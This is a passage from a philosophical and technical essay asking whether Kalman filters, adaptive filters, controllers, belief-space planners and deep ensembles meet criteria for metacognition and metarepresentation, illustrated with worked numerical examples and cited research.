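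A Kalman filter with the wrong noise settings can still pass a test of its average normalised innovation squared. In *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization*, Chen, Biggie and colleagues (2023) simulated a particle moving in two dimensions, with true process noise levels of 1 and 2 and true measurement noise levels of 0.2 and 0.1. Over 100 runs, a filter with these values and a filter set to 0.855 and 3.000 for process noise and 0.122 and 0.294 for measurement noise both had an average of 2. Only the spread of the values differed, so they added it to the test.

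On the canal, a filter's misjudgement of its own error can be even harder to detect. A filter set to a process variance of 2.49 and a sensor variance of 2.76 has a gain of 0.6 and reports a variance of 1.66, but its mean squared error is 1.90. Its normalised innovations have the right average and spread. Only their order shows the problem, since a reading above the prediction tends to be followed by one below it as the filter overshoots and then corrects.

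Many tracking systems also reject readings that lie too far from the prediction, which is called gating. This protects the estimate from reflections off bridges, but it distorts the test. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the usual reference values do not apply to the readings that are kept. If a correctly tuned filter on the canal drops every reading more than two standard deviations from its prediction, the squared values for the remaining readings average about 0.77 instead of 1. An engineer who overlooked this would call the filter underconfident and might shrink its variance, which would make it overconfident.

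### Filters that learn from their own errors

The plain filter computes e and S every minute, so it already has the quantities the consistency test needs, but it uses them only to correct the position. An adaptive filter also uses the innovations to revise its noise settings while it runs, so its variance comes to depend on the readings.

Möller and colleagues came to the problem from neuroscience. An animal that tracks how much food a place yields faces the same two kinds of noise as the filter, since the average yield drifts and each visit varies around it. A Kalman filter would be the ideal tool, but it requires values for both noise levels, and an animal has no engineer to supply them. Möller and colleagues proposed a simpler learner that keeps a running estimate *m* of the average reward and a running estimate *s* of the standard deviation of rewards. After each reward it computes a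 scaled prediction error and makes two updates:

δ = (reward − m) / s  
m ← m + αₘ δ  
s ← s + αₛ (δ² − 1)

The constants αₘ and αₛ set the speed of learning. If *s* is right, δ² averages 1 and *s* stays about the same. If errors are consistently larger than *s* implies, δ² averages more than 1 and *s* rises. The learner in effect runs the consistency test on every trial.

The learner also applies to the boat. Suppose *m* is 50 and *s* is 2, with the rates from their simulations, αₘ = 1 and αₛ = 0.01. A reading of 90 gives a δ of 20 and raises *s* to about 6. The next few readings move the estimate only about a third as far as they would have if *s* had stayed at 2. The plain filter's variance did not change after the same reading.

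Möller and colleagues tested the learner on simulated rewards whose average drifted with a standard deviation of 1 per trial, while the observation noise ranged from low to high. They compared it with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of learning that corrects its prediction by a fixed fraction of each error. As the noise grew, the rule's predictions fluctuated more widely, but the learner's did not. The learner's accuracy approached that of a Kalman filter given the true noise levels from the start.

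An adaptive filter cannot determine the cause of a large innovation from that innovation alone. It should raise *r* and give readings less weight if the sensor has failed, but raise *q* and give them more weight if the boat has started its engine. The learner above attributes every surprise to observation noise, so it would be slow to catch up after a real jump. Möller and colleagues mention a more elaborate model by Piray and Daw that tracks both kinds of noise.

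A separate program can also tune the filter. Both papers by Chen and colleagues describe a search procedure that tries out noise settings, typically on simulated data, and keeps those that pass the consistency tests. The result is an ordinary filter with better noise settings. The search is part of the engineer's work, as it would be if the engineer did it by hand.

### Flexibility, transfer and control

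Taken alone, with nothing acting on their output, the two kinds of filter come out as follows on three of the four criteria.

| Criterion | Plain filter | Adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility, weak | Pass | Pass |
| Flexibility, strong | Fail | Pass |
| Transfer, weak | Pass only if the timing or quality of readings varies | Pass |
| Transfer, strong | Fail | Fail |
| Behavioural control, weak | Pass | Pass |
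| Behavioural control, strong | Fail | Fail |

Both filters easily pass the weak test of flexibility, because one variance can determine the gain, which readings to reject and the radius of a circle on a map. Only the adaptive filter passes the strong test, because it revises, without help from an engineer, the noise settings from which it computes its variance. Its rule for revising them is fixed, but a brain's rules for learning may also be fixed at some level, and the criterion does not require every rule to be revisable. It is more troubling that the adaptive filter needs only one extra line of arithmetic to pass the strong test.

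For transfer, an error estimate has to be larger where errors are larger. A settled plain filter with regular readings gives a variance of 1.56 every minute, so, like the thermometer that always prints the same accuracy, it does not help tell good estimates from bad, however well calibrated it is. If readings arrive irregularly, the variance and the errors both grow during the gaps. This works on any stretch of canal where the noise settings hold. On a windier stretch, the boat drifts more but the plain filter's variances stay the same. An adaptive filter can follow such a change if its rule was built to detect that kind of change. In the simulations by Möller and colleagues, prediction errors grew with the observation noise for every learner, so a larger *s* went with larger errors.

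Neither filter passes the strong test, because each has only one task. An engineer who wants to switch one from tracking boats to tracking temperatures must supply new equations and noise levels. The normalised innovation squared comes closest to a common scale, because it has no units and should average 1 in both tasks. But it measures how surprising the last reading was, not how likely the present estimate is to be right.

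Both filters pass the weak test of behavioural control, because the predicted variance sets the gain every minute. This goes beyond the automatic weighting of sight and touch in Nagel's example, since the gain formula takes the variance as an input. An engineer could replace the gain calculation with a stored list of gains, or with the constant 0.39 once the filter has settled. The boat's estimated position would be the same, but the program would contain no variance and would fail the test. Whether a filter passes the weak test therefore depends on its mechanism and cannot be determined from its output.

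Both fail the strong test because they output an estimate every minute, however large the variance. A gated filter can reject a reading, which is a little like abstaining, but it still outputs an estimate.

### What the variance is about

If the filter represents any of its own states, the obvious place to look is the variance, which has two plausible interpretations.

On the error interpretation, the variance is about the filter's estimate. Chen and colleagues define the covariance this way, as the expected squared difference between the true state and the estimate, given the readings so far. Consistency tests also fit this interpretation, because under them the variance counts as correct or incorrect depending on how far off the filter's own estimates are.

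On the world interpretation, the variance describes where the boat might be, given the readings. The probabilities of its possible positions form a normal curve, with the estimate at the peak and P measuring the width. The circle on a phone's map can be interpreted the same way.

In the plain filter, the variance of the position given the readings equals the expected squared error of the estimate, because the estimate is the mean of that distribution. The calculation therefore cannot settle which of the two P describes. The two quantities differ when the estimate is no longer the best one. Suppose an engineer fixes the gain at 0.6 to save computing and updates the variance by a more general formula, P = (1 − K)² P⁻ + K² r, which gives the correct error for any gain. In the canal example, P settles at 1.90, while the variance given the readings is only 1.56, which a better filter could achieve.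 The 1.90 therefore describes this filter's error. A defender of the world interpretation could call it the variance of the position given only the filter's estimate, but that description also refers to the estimate.

In *Probabilistic Representations in Perception*, the philosopher Steven Gross raises a related question about perception. He asks whether probabilities in the brain belong to the content of a representation or to the attitude that goes with it. Someone who believes that there is a 70 per cent chance that it is cold has a belief about a probability, whereas someone who is 70 per cent confident that it is cold has a belief about the weather, and the 70 per cent is how firmly they hold it. In the filter's case, P could be part of the content, with the filter representing how probability is spread over positions, or it could belong to the attitude, as the firmness with which the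 filter represents a position.

Gross gives several considerations but reaches no verdict. Holding a belief with some degree of confidence takes less sophistication than having a belief about probability, which in people requires the concept of probability. This favours the attitude option for simple creatures, though evolution might have built representations of probability directly into perception, and an engineer can do the same for a filter. The content option also seems to require objective probabilities for the representation to match, and it is unclear what these would be for a boat that is already at a definite place.

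The covariance matrix gives position and velocity different degrees of uncertainty within one state, but Gross, who considers arguments of this kind, would probably not accept that as support for the content option. A joint distribution over positions and velocities still assigns a single probability to each combination, so it is one attitude towards a larger set of possibilities. Gross also reports the philosopher Nicholas Shea's condition for separating attitude from content, which is that the same vehicle should be reusable in different roles. A filter appears to meet this condition, since it stores x̂ and P separately and can pair the same position with any variance.

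The attitude option fits the bare filter well, because P's only role there is to determine how far new evidence moves the estimate, as a degree of confidence does. But P is not about the filter on either option. On the attitude option it is about nothing, because a degree of confidence does not represent confidence, and on the other option it is about the boat's possible positions. P is a metarepresentation only on the error interpretation.

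Correlation cannot settle whether P represents the spread of the boat's possible positions or the expected error of the filter's estimate. Sebastián and Artiga argue in *Information and Metacognition* that correlational theories cannot distinguish a representation of a representation from one that another representation merely causes. In their example, the brain sees a moving red object, represents its colour and motion separately, and then combines them. The combined state correlates at least as closely with the earlier representation of motion as with the moving object, so a correlational theory would have the unwelcome result that it is a representation of a representation. In the filter, the two candidates are even harder to separate. When the sensor drops out, the spread of possible positions and the expected error grow by the same amount at the same moment, so no correlation could favour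 one over the other.

The error interpretation, even if correct, does not show that the plain filter monitors itself. The variance fails Proust's condition of causal contiguity because it does not depend on anything that happened while the filter was estimating this boat's position. It would have been the same if every reading had been different. It resembles a teacher's forecast, made before the exam, of how far off the average pupil's mark will be.

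### Whether prediction errors represent predictions

The innovation is a more promising candidate for metarepresentation, because it does depend on how the filter's prediction turned out. Nicholas Shea's *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014) argues that a very similar signal in the brain is metarepresentational. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues had found that certain dopamine neurons in monkeys fire more when juice arrives unexpectedly, do not respond to juice that a cue has signalled, and fire less when the signalled juice fails to come. Neuroscientists take the signal to be the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, which the brain uses to adjust its expectation.

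Shea sets a fairly strict test for metarepresentation: whether a signal is correct must depend partly on what another representation represents. A note that a map is torn would fail because it concerns the map but not what the map shows, while a note that the map puts a bridge too far north would pass. According to Shea, reward prediction errors pass because they have two contents that both concern the expectation. The indicative content is that the expected reward differs from the current feedback, and by how much. The imperative content is an instruction to revise the expectation up or down in proportion. Shea calls such signals "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Ruth Millikan's term for signals that describe and direct at once. Millikan's standard example is the honeybee's dance, which indicates where nectar is and sends other bees there.

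The innovation has the same structure. An innovation of +3 is correct if the reading lies 3 metres beyond the predicted position, so its correctness condition refers to what the prediction represents. The filter responds by moving its estimate up by 3 times the gain. It need not matter that engineers designed the innovation for this job, whereas learning and evolution shaped the dopamine signal. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, derive content from the functions of a signal's sender and receiver, and count explicit design among the sources of such functions. They extend Shea's argument from reward to prediction errors in general, on the hypothesis that the brain is a hierarchy of models that predict their input and pass on the errors. A Kalman filter is like one layer of such a hierarchy. Its innovation would represent the inaccuracy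 of a single prediction, not of the model that produced it.

Pain and Mann consider the objection that a representation of a representation should come after the one it is about, yet here the error signal keeps the first-order representation accurate. They reply that keeping a representation accurate is different from giving it its content. The filter's stored number represents the boat's position because of how the engineer connected it to the sensor and wrote the equations. If the innovations stopped, the number would soon be badly wrong, but it would still represent the boat's position.

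The main published objection comes from the philosopher Carrie Figdor. Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, accepts that prediction errors are about something but denies that they are representations. On this view they are evaluations, a separate kind of state with its own way of going wrong. A belief is true or false, whereas an evaluation can be too large or too small and so exaggerate or play down the discrepancy. Figdor's case against Shea has three main parts:

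- The imperative content is at best optional, since the brain may give an error little weight and leave the prediction alone.
- If the indicative content only marks a prediction as false, it treats a near miss and a wild one alike, though they call for different responses.
- The brain sends no error signal when a prediction is right. A genuine representation of a prediction's accuracy should report success as well as failure.

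These objections are weaker against the filter than against the brain. The plain filter multiplies every innovation by the gain and applies it, so correction is optional only if the system also gates its readings. When the prediction is exactly right, the filter still computes an innovation of zero and processes it like any other value, so success also produces a signal. As for near misses, Shea's account says that the signal carries the size of the discrepancy, and a numerical innovation does. Figdor's deeper objection remains, which is that a difference is not a state of affairs for a signal to match, and that treating it as one would add objects to the world merely to save a theory. This will not persuade someone who accepts differences as facts, such as the fact that one tower is 10 metres taller than another.

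The filter also has a difficulty of its own, because an innovation compares the prediction with a noisy reading, not with the boat's true position. Once the filter on the canal has settled, sensor noise accounts for 61 per cent of the average squared innovation, so the innovation is usually a poor measure of the prediction's true error. The gain compensates by passing on only 39 per cent of the innovation, the share that the filter's own uncertainty accounts for. In this sense the variance helps to separate the filter's own errors from the sensor's.

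If Shea's argument carries over, even the plainest Kalman filter contains a representation of its own prediction. That representation is distinct from the uncertainty estimate and, in the plain filter, never affects it. In the adaptive filter it does, through a correction term, δ² − 1, that compares the size of an actual error with the size expected given *s*. By Shea's reasoning, the term's indicative content would be that *s* is too small or too large, and its imperative content would be that *s* should change. The system would then represent the inaccuracy of its own uncertainty estimate. Figdor would call the same term an evaluation, and would presumably deny that the filter meets the criterion.

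It is therefore disputed whether either filter has the weak form of metarepresentation, though the adaptive one has a much stronger claim to it. Both fail the strong form, because nothing in either program classifies a number as an error or as its own. The correction formulas would run in exactly the same way if an engineer gave them the predictions and variances of a second filter on another canal, along with that canal's readings.

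## Kalman filters inside a controller

A bare filter fails the strong test of behavioural control because it only outputs an estimate. Suppose the boat on the canal has a motor and a mooring, and a program uses the estimate to decide every minute how far to push the boat. Engineers call the standard design a linear-quadratic-Gaussian controller because it assumes that the boat responds linearly to a push, the program minimises a quadratic cost (a sum of squares), and the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed).

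### Why the best push ignores the variance

Let the cost each minute be the squared distance from the mooring plus twice the square of the push, with the same drift and sensor as before (variances of 1 and 4). If the boat is at a known position x, the lowest cost that any series of pushes can achieve from then on is 2x², plus a constant. The program has only an estimate x̂ with variance P, so the expected value of x² is x̂² + P. Apart from a constant, a push of u therefore costs

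2u² + 2[(x̂ + u)² + P + 1],

where the final 1 is the variance that the next minute's drift will add. P raises the cost of every push by the same amount, so it has no bearing on which push is cheapest. The minimum is at u = −0.5 x̂, which means pushing the boat half the estimated distance back. If the estimate is 10 metres, the push is 5 metres, whether the variance is 1.56, or 6.56 after five minutes without a sensor, or 100.

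Uncertainty about the position still raises the controller's average cost, from 2 a minute if it always had the exact position to 3.56. The difference of 1.56 is the filter's variance. Lowering the variance would reduce the cost, but no push on the canal can do that. The filter adds each push to its prediction, so a push moves the boat and the estimate by the same amount and leaves the error between them unchanged. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* (2015) state this as a lemma for linear systems in general.

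Stanford's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009) gives the general solution, in which the best action is a fixed gain times the state estimate. That gain does not depend on the noise variances or the error covariance. The controller treats the estimate "as if it were the actual state", which engineers call certainty equivalence.

The variance does affect how the boat responds to its next reading. Suppose the filter predicts that the boat is at the mooring and a reading puts it 10 metres away. The settled filter has a gain of 0.39, so it moves the estimate to 3.9 metres and the program pushes the boat back by about 2 metres. After a five-minute sensor failure the gain is 0.65, so the estimate moves to 6.5 metres and the push is about 3.3 metres. A larger variance makes the boat react more strongly to new evidence, but never makes it wait, slow down or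 take an extra reading. Rosa's program similarly acts on an 85 per cent confidence as though it were certain, but unlike that program, the filter goes on using its uncertainty to weigh evidence.

The controller therefore passes the weak test of behavioural control and fails the strong one, exactly like the filter inside it.

Certainty equivalence doesn't hold for every control problem. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) states it for problems with no limits on positions or actions. If there were a weir 3 metres beyond the mooring, the penalty for overshooting would no longer be just the squared distance from the mooring, and the best stopping point would be further from the weir when the variance was larger.

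### Caution and probing

Uncertainty about the motor also changes the best action. Åström's 1975 survey, *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, considers controllers that have to estimate the properties of the machine they control. Suppose the boat's position x is known, a push of u moves the boat by b times u, and the program estimates b as 1 with a variance of p. A program that looks only one minute ahead minimises (x + u)² + p u², so the best push is −x / (1 + p). With a variance of 0, it pushes the boat the whole way back. With a variance of 1 it pushes half as hard, and with a variance of 9 a tenth as hard.

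Åström calls this cautious control and describes how it can fail. A weak push reveals little about the motor, so the estimate of b may get worse, which makes the next push weaker still. The control signal can then stay at zero for long periods, which Åström calls the turn-off effect. Whether this passes the strong test is disputed. Uncertainty makes the program push more weakly, and it may in effect abstain, but nothing in it distinguishes declining to act from acting very gently.

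In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that a controller of an uncertain process must both steer the process and probe it, so that it can steer better later. He called this dual control. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study one of the simplest cases, in which the observation is an unknown number θ times the input u, plus noise with a variance of 1. If the variance of θ is P before the observation, it is P / (1 + Pu²) afterwards. When P is 4, an input of 0 leaves the variance at 4, an input of 1 cuts it to 0.8, and an input of 2 cuts it to 0.24. A larger input than the immediate task needs may therefore improve later control.

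An optimal dual controller stops probing when it has learned enough. The one derived in *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) adds a random term to its actions while its data are insufficient, then becomes an ordinary certainty-equivalence controller. Such a design passes the strong test because its lack of information causes it to gather more. A dual controller doesn't need a separate objective for exploration. In *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026), the expected squared error splits algebraically into a term for reaching the best operating point, as currently estimated, and a term for the uncertainty of that estimate, so a controller that minimises the whole sum also explores.

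A controller that can reduce its uncertainty does not always have a reason to do so. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse argued that, in linear-quadratic problems, certainty equivalence holds if and only if actions cannot affect the estimation error. Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel later found a counterexample to the "only if" half, in which certainty equivalence is optimal although actions do affect the error. Wang and colleagues show how this can happen in a single step, where a larger input may shrink the variance without changing the expected future cost. So if such a controller does not act to reduce its uncertainty, an observer cannot conclude that it is unable to.

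### A robot that takes a detour

Dual controllers probe the machine they control. A robot can also reduce the uncertainty about its own position by moving to where its sensors work better. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, shows that making sensor noise depend on position is enough to make this worthwhile. In the example, the predicted variance is 2 whether the agent stays at position 0 or moves to position 2. If the sensor is equally good everywhere, both actions yield the same information. If the noise variance is instead 1 plus the square of the position, the Kalman gain is 2/3 for staying and 2/7 for moving, and staying yields about three times as much information.

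Planning in belief space uses such differences. A belief here is a probability distribution over positions, and the planner chooses among sequences of beliefs as a route planner chooses among sequences of places. In *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations*, Platt, Tedrake and colleagues include the final covariance in the objective their planner minimizes, so it can choose actions to gather information. They also prove that if the system and its sensors are linear with constant noise, the method reduces to the standard controller and acts on the estimate alone. Although the planner penalizes uncertainty, it would therefore leave the boat on the canal exactly where the simpler program would.

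Suppose a robot has to reach a charging dock 20 metres away. Its position variance grows by 0.01 square metres per metre travelled without a landmark in view. This linear growth is a simplification borrowed from *Gaussian Belief Space Path Planning for Minimum Sensing Navigation* (2021). A detour past a pillar is 26 metres long, with 14 metres to the pillar and 12 from there to the dock. At the pillar, the robot can measure its position with a noise variance of 0.04 square metres. The planner minimises the distance in metres plus 20 times the variance on arrival, because a robot with a poor position estimate may miss the dock.

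| Variance at the start | Arrival variance, direct | Cost, direct | Arrival variance, detour | Cost, detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 26.0 | 0.15 | 29.1 | Direct |
| 1.00 | 1.20 | 44.0 | 0.16 | 29.2 | Detour |

The robot's estimated position is the same in both rows. In the second row, the trip to the pillar adds 0.14 to the starting variance, giving 1.14. The measurement reduces this to 1.14 × 0.04 / 1.18, or about 0.04, and the last 12 metres bring it to 0.16. The two routes are equally good when the starting variance is about 0.26, a typical error of half a metre. Above that, the robot detours to the pillar to measure its position.

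Roy and Thrun, in *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots*, took an idea from ships that stay near a coast to keep track of their position. They described a robot's state by its coordinates, its heading and the entropy of its position estimate, which measures how spread out the estimate is, and they rewarded the robot for arriving with low entropy. On a map of the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History, which has large open spaces, a conventional planner drove straight to the goal, while the coastal planner first drove to an obstacle to fix its position. The coastal planner arrived with less uncertainty at every laser range tested, and its advantage was largest when the range was short. Roy, Burgard and colleagues (1999), in *Coastal Navigation*, used the method on the tour-guide robot Minerva during its two weeks in the museum.

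Other planners use more actions when uncertainty is higher. The planner in *Act, Perceive, and Plan in Belief Space for Robot Localization* (2020) searches for actions that will reduce the robot's uncertainty to a required level, and estimates that it will need more of them when the entropy is high.

| Design | What its uncertainty changes | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic-Gaussian controller | How far a reading moves the estimate | Pass | Fail |
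| Cautious controller | How hard it pushes | Pass | Disputed |
| Dual controller | Whether it probes | Pass | Pass |
| Belief-space planner | Where it goes and for how long | Pass | Pass |

The detour also satisfies Proust's condition on function, which the pupil reflex failed, because its purpose is to gain information. Whether it is flexible in the strong sense depends on when the robot plans. Roy and Thrun computed the best action for every combination of position and entropy in advance, so for a given goal their robot followed a fixed table. A robot that plans afresh for each trip is more flexible. If the detour to the pillar were 15 metres longer than the direct route instead of 6, the planner would take it only if the starting variance were at least about 0.8, and no engineer would have to reset a threshold. The navigation app, by contrast, has a fixed threshold and withholds instructions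 whenever its radius exceeds 30 metres.

The planner also has a better claim to weak metarepresentation than the bare filter, because it compares two futures in which the robot is at the same dock and differs only in how well it can tell where it is. Even if, on the world interpretation, the planner is comparing two spreads of possible positions, the description has to mention the robot's information, since each spread is relative to the readings the robot will have received. The planner does not meet the strong form because, like the bare filter, it would do the same arithmetic with another system's variance.

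### People reaching in the dark

Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), in *An Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, tested whether people track a moving hand as a Kalman filter would. Eight participants did 300 trials each. In each trial they saw their arm for two seconds, then the light went out and they moved the hand slowly left or right until a tone sounded. Motors pushed the hand along, resisted it or applied no force. The participants then used a trackball in the other hand to place a cursor where they thought their unseen thumb was.

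Participants overestimated how far they had moved, by an average that reached 0.9 centimetres after one second and then slowly declined. The variance of their answers rose during the first second and then levelled off at about 2 square centimetres. A helping force increased the overestimate and a resisting force reduced it, but neither affected the variance.

A Kalman filter reproduced all of this. It predicted the hand's movement from the motor command and corrected the prediction with the sense of position from muscles and joints. Its variance started at zero, because the participant had just seen the arm, and rose until the corrections balanced the new noise, the same balance that the boat's variance reached by falling. Models that used only the motor command, or only sensation, could not reproduce the pattern. But the researchers had to set the filter to overestimate the effect of force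 on the arm, which built in the direction of the error. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan's *Forward dynamic models in human motor control* defends this setting by pointing out that people also tend to reach too short in pointing tasks.

The fit is evidence that the brain combines prediction and sensation with roughly the right weights, but weaker evidence that it computes a variance. The 2 square centimetres measure the scatter of people's answers, and a nervous system that had learned a suitable sequence of gains would produce the same scatter. The importance of prediction is also disputed. *Pointing to One's Moving Hand* reports that people brought one index fingertip to the other as accurately when an experimenter moved the target hand as when they moved it themselves, although only their own movement came with a motor command to predict from. According to the review *Embodied sensorimotor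 control*, researchers who apply optimal control theory to movement still usually assume a state estimator, a control policy and linear-Gaussian behaviour.

If the filter account is right, people would be passing the weak test of behavioural control all day without being aware of it, since nobody feeling for a light switch in the dark notices a gain falling or a variance levelling off. Shea and colleagues could accept this, because their system 1 metacognition needs no awareness. Anyone who takes metacognition as a sign of awareness, however, cannot use the weak form as evidence. The experiment does not show that people are unable to notice their uncertainty, because participants were asked where their hand was but not how sure they were.

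The motor system may also act cautiously. People's grip changes when they reach for an object without being able to see, and *A Computational Model for Aperture Control in Reach-to-Grasp Movement* reproduces this effect with Kalman filters that predict how variable the hand's position will be. The model opens the hand wide enough to allow for that variability, much as the boat stops further from the weir when its position is less certain. People presumably make this allowance without deciding to.

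### Vehicles that engineers call self-aware

Some engineers describe state estimators in terms of awareness and mean it as more than a figure of speech. *Learning Self-Awareness for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ravanbakhsh, Baydoun, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2020) defines self-awareness as an agent's understanding of its own capacities and limitations. The vehicle in the paper learns one model of its positions, which switches between several patterns of movement, and a set of neural networks that model what its camera sees.

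In practice, "self-awareness" covers a model of normal experience and a way to detect when that model fails. *Self-awareness in intelligent vehicles* (2020) describes vehicles that learn probabilistic filtering models during a reference task. It treats anomaly detection as an important step towards self-awareness because it would let a vehicle switch to a different strategy. In *Learning Multi-Modal Self-Awareness Models for Autonomous Vehicles from Human Driving* (2018), the anomaly signal is an innovation, the same kind of difference between prediction and observation that the canal filter computes every minute. The researchers trained the models on normal driving and tested them on manoeuvres such as a U-turn to avoid an obstacle and an emergency stop. The signal was higher during the abnormal parts.

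This falls short of the definition. The models learn what the vehicle usually does and sees, but its capacities also include things it has never done. A large innovation is some evidence of a limitation, because it marks a situation the model does not cover well, but it can equally come from a faulty sensor or a pedestrian. The 2018 tests used the signal only to detect abnormal episodes, so the detector was a bare estimator. If it were connected to a controller that slowed the vehicle down or gathered more data when the innovations grew, it would pass the strong test of behavioural control for the same reason as the robot that turned aside to the pillar.

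## Deep ensembles: uncertainty from disagreement between networks

A Kalman filter can estimate the likely size of its error because an engineer has supplied equations for the boat's movement and figures for the noise. Nobody can write such equations for telling a cat from a fox in a photograph, so engineers train a neural network on labelled examples until its outputs match the labels. The network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, sometimes many millions of them. An image classifier of this kind outputs a probability for each possible label, but it often gives a high probability to a wrong label, particularly when the image is unlike those in the training set.

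*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training several networks on the same task and treating the differences between their answers as a sign of uncertainty.

### Training five networks instead of one

The procedure has three steps:

1. Give each of several networks, by default five, its own random starting weights.
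2. Train each network separately on the whole training set, in a random order.
3. For a new input, average the probabilities that the networks output.

The training uses a proper scoring rule, under which no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. This rewards a network for accurate probabilities as well as right answers. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried adding slightly altered inputs to the training, which helped on some datasets but not others.

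Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps from their starting values, and a large network can fit the same examples with many different sets of weights. Two networks trained on the same examples therefore tend to agree on similar inputs but may disagree on others. Designers of older ensembles, often made of decision trees, commonly trained each model on a different random sample of the data. A sample of the same size drawn with replacement contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training on such samples made their ensembles worse, and that random starting weights and a random ordering of the examples produced enough variety.

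### Two ensembles with the same average

Suppose five networks each output the probability that a photograph shows a cat. If all five output 0.5, their average is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if they output 0.99, 0.99, 0.5, 0.01 and 0.01, so a user who sees only the average cannot tell whether the networks agree.

Entropy can. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p* of "yes", it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

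which measures in bits how uncertain the answer is. It is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, about 0.08 when *p* is 0.99, and 0 when *p* is 1. If M networks output the probabilities p₁ to p_M, with average p̄, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The right side is the mean entropy of the individual networks plus a remainder, I, called the mutual information. If a network is picked at random and an answer is drawn according to its probability, I is how much you would learn about the answer, on average, from being told which network was picked. If all the networks give the same probability, you would learn nothing and I is 0.

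| | Undecided ensemble | Split ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total entropy | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Mean entropy of the networks | 1.00 bit | 0.26 bits |
| Disagreement, I | 0 bits | 0.74 bits |

In the split ensemble, four networks have an entropy of 0.08 and one has an entropy of 1, so their mean entropy is 0.26. Subtracting this from the averaged prediction's entropy of 1 leaves 0.74, which measures the disagreement between the networks.

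Machine-learning researchers usually interpret the mean entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. On this interpretation, the undecided ensemble's photograph is ambiguous, perhaps because it is badly blurred, while the split ensemble's photograph is one that the training examples did not teach the networks to classify. The variance of numerical predictions can be divided similarly. If five networks predict a boat's position as 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 metres, each with a variance of 4, the combined variance is 6, of which 4 comes from the individual networks and 2 from the spread of their predictions.

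Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics but dispute the interpretation. A learner that knows nothing about the right probability should treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest in that state, but mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the networks output 0 and the other half output 1, although a learner in that state has ruled out everything in between. An ensemble with evenly spread outputs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would score only 0.26 bits. Mutual information therefore measures how strongly the networks disagree, which is only part of what people mean by ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues add that five or ten networks are a very small sample of the possible ones, which makes the estimate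 rough.

### Accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar data

In the original experiments, ensembles were more accurate than single networks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the error rate fell from 22.2 per cent for one network to 19.1 per cent for five and 18.7 per cent for ten. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, so none of the available answers was right. The entropy of the averaged prediction rose as they added networks, which means the ensemble became less confident about the letters. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

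Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger test in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of the test images, covering 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. For each version they measured the calibration error, which is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The table gives this gap in percentage points for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and for ImageNet. Temperature scaling uses held-out data to fit a single correction that makes all of a network's probabilities more or less extreme.

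| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling was slightly better calibrated than the ensemble in the easiest cases (a calibration error of 2.2 points against 3.1 at the lower quartile), but it had been fitted to clean images and lost this advantage under heavier corruption. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five networks.

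The results were less impressive on other kinds of data. In predicting clicks on advertisements, the ensemble had a median calibration error of 10.0 points, compared with 9.7 for the single network. In another test, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and mixed in sequences from 60 unfamiliar classes. Ensembles did best, but the predictions they made with at least 90 per cent confidence were right less than 65 per cent of the time. With every method, the uncertainty estimates got worse as the data moved further from the training set.

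All of these figures describe the averaged probability, which would be the same if nobody computed the disagreement.

### What the disagreement measures

Networks in an ensemble disagree more on unfamiliar images, but this disagreement adds little to the individual networks' own uncertainty as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested the long-held assumption that networks disagree more on unfamiliar data because the training examples constrain them less there. They used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Each network was also less confident on the unfamiliar images, and when the researchers compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the disagreement was nearly identical.

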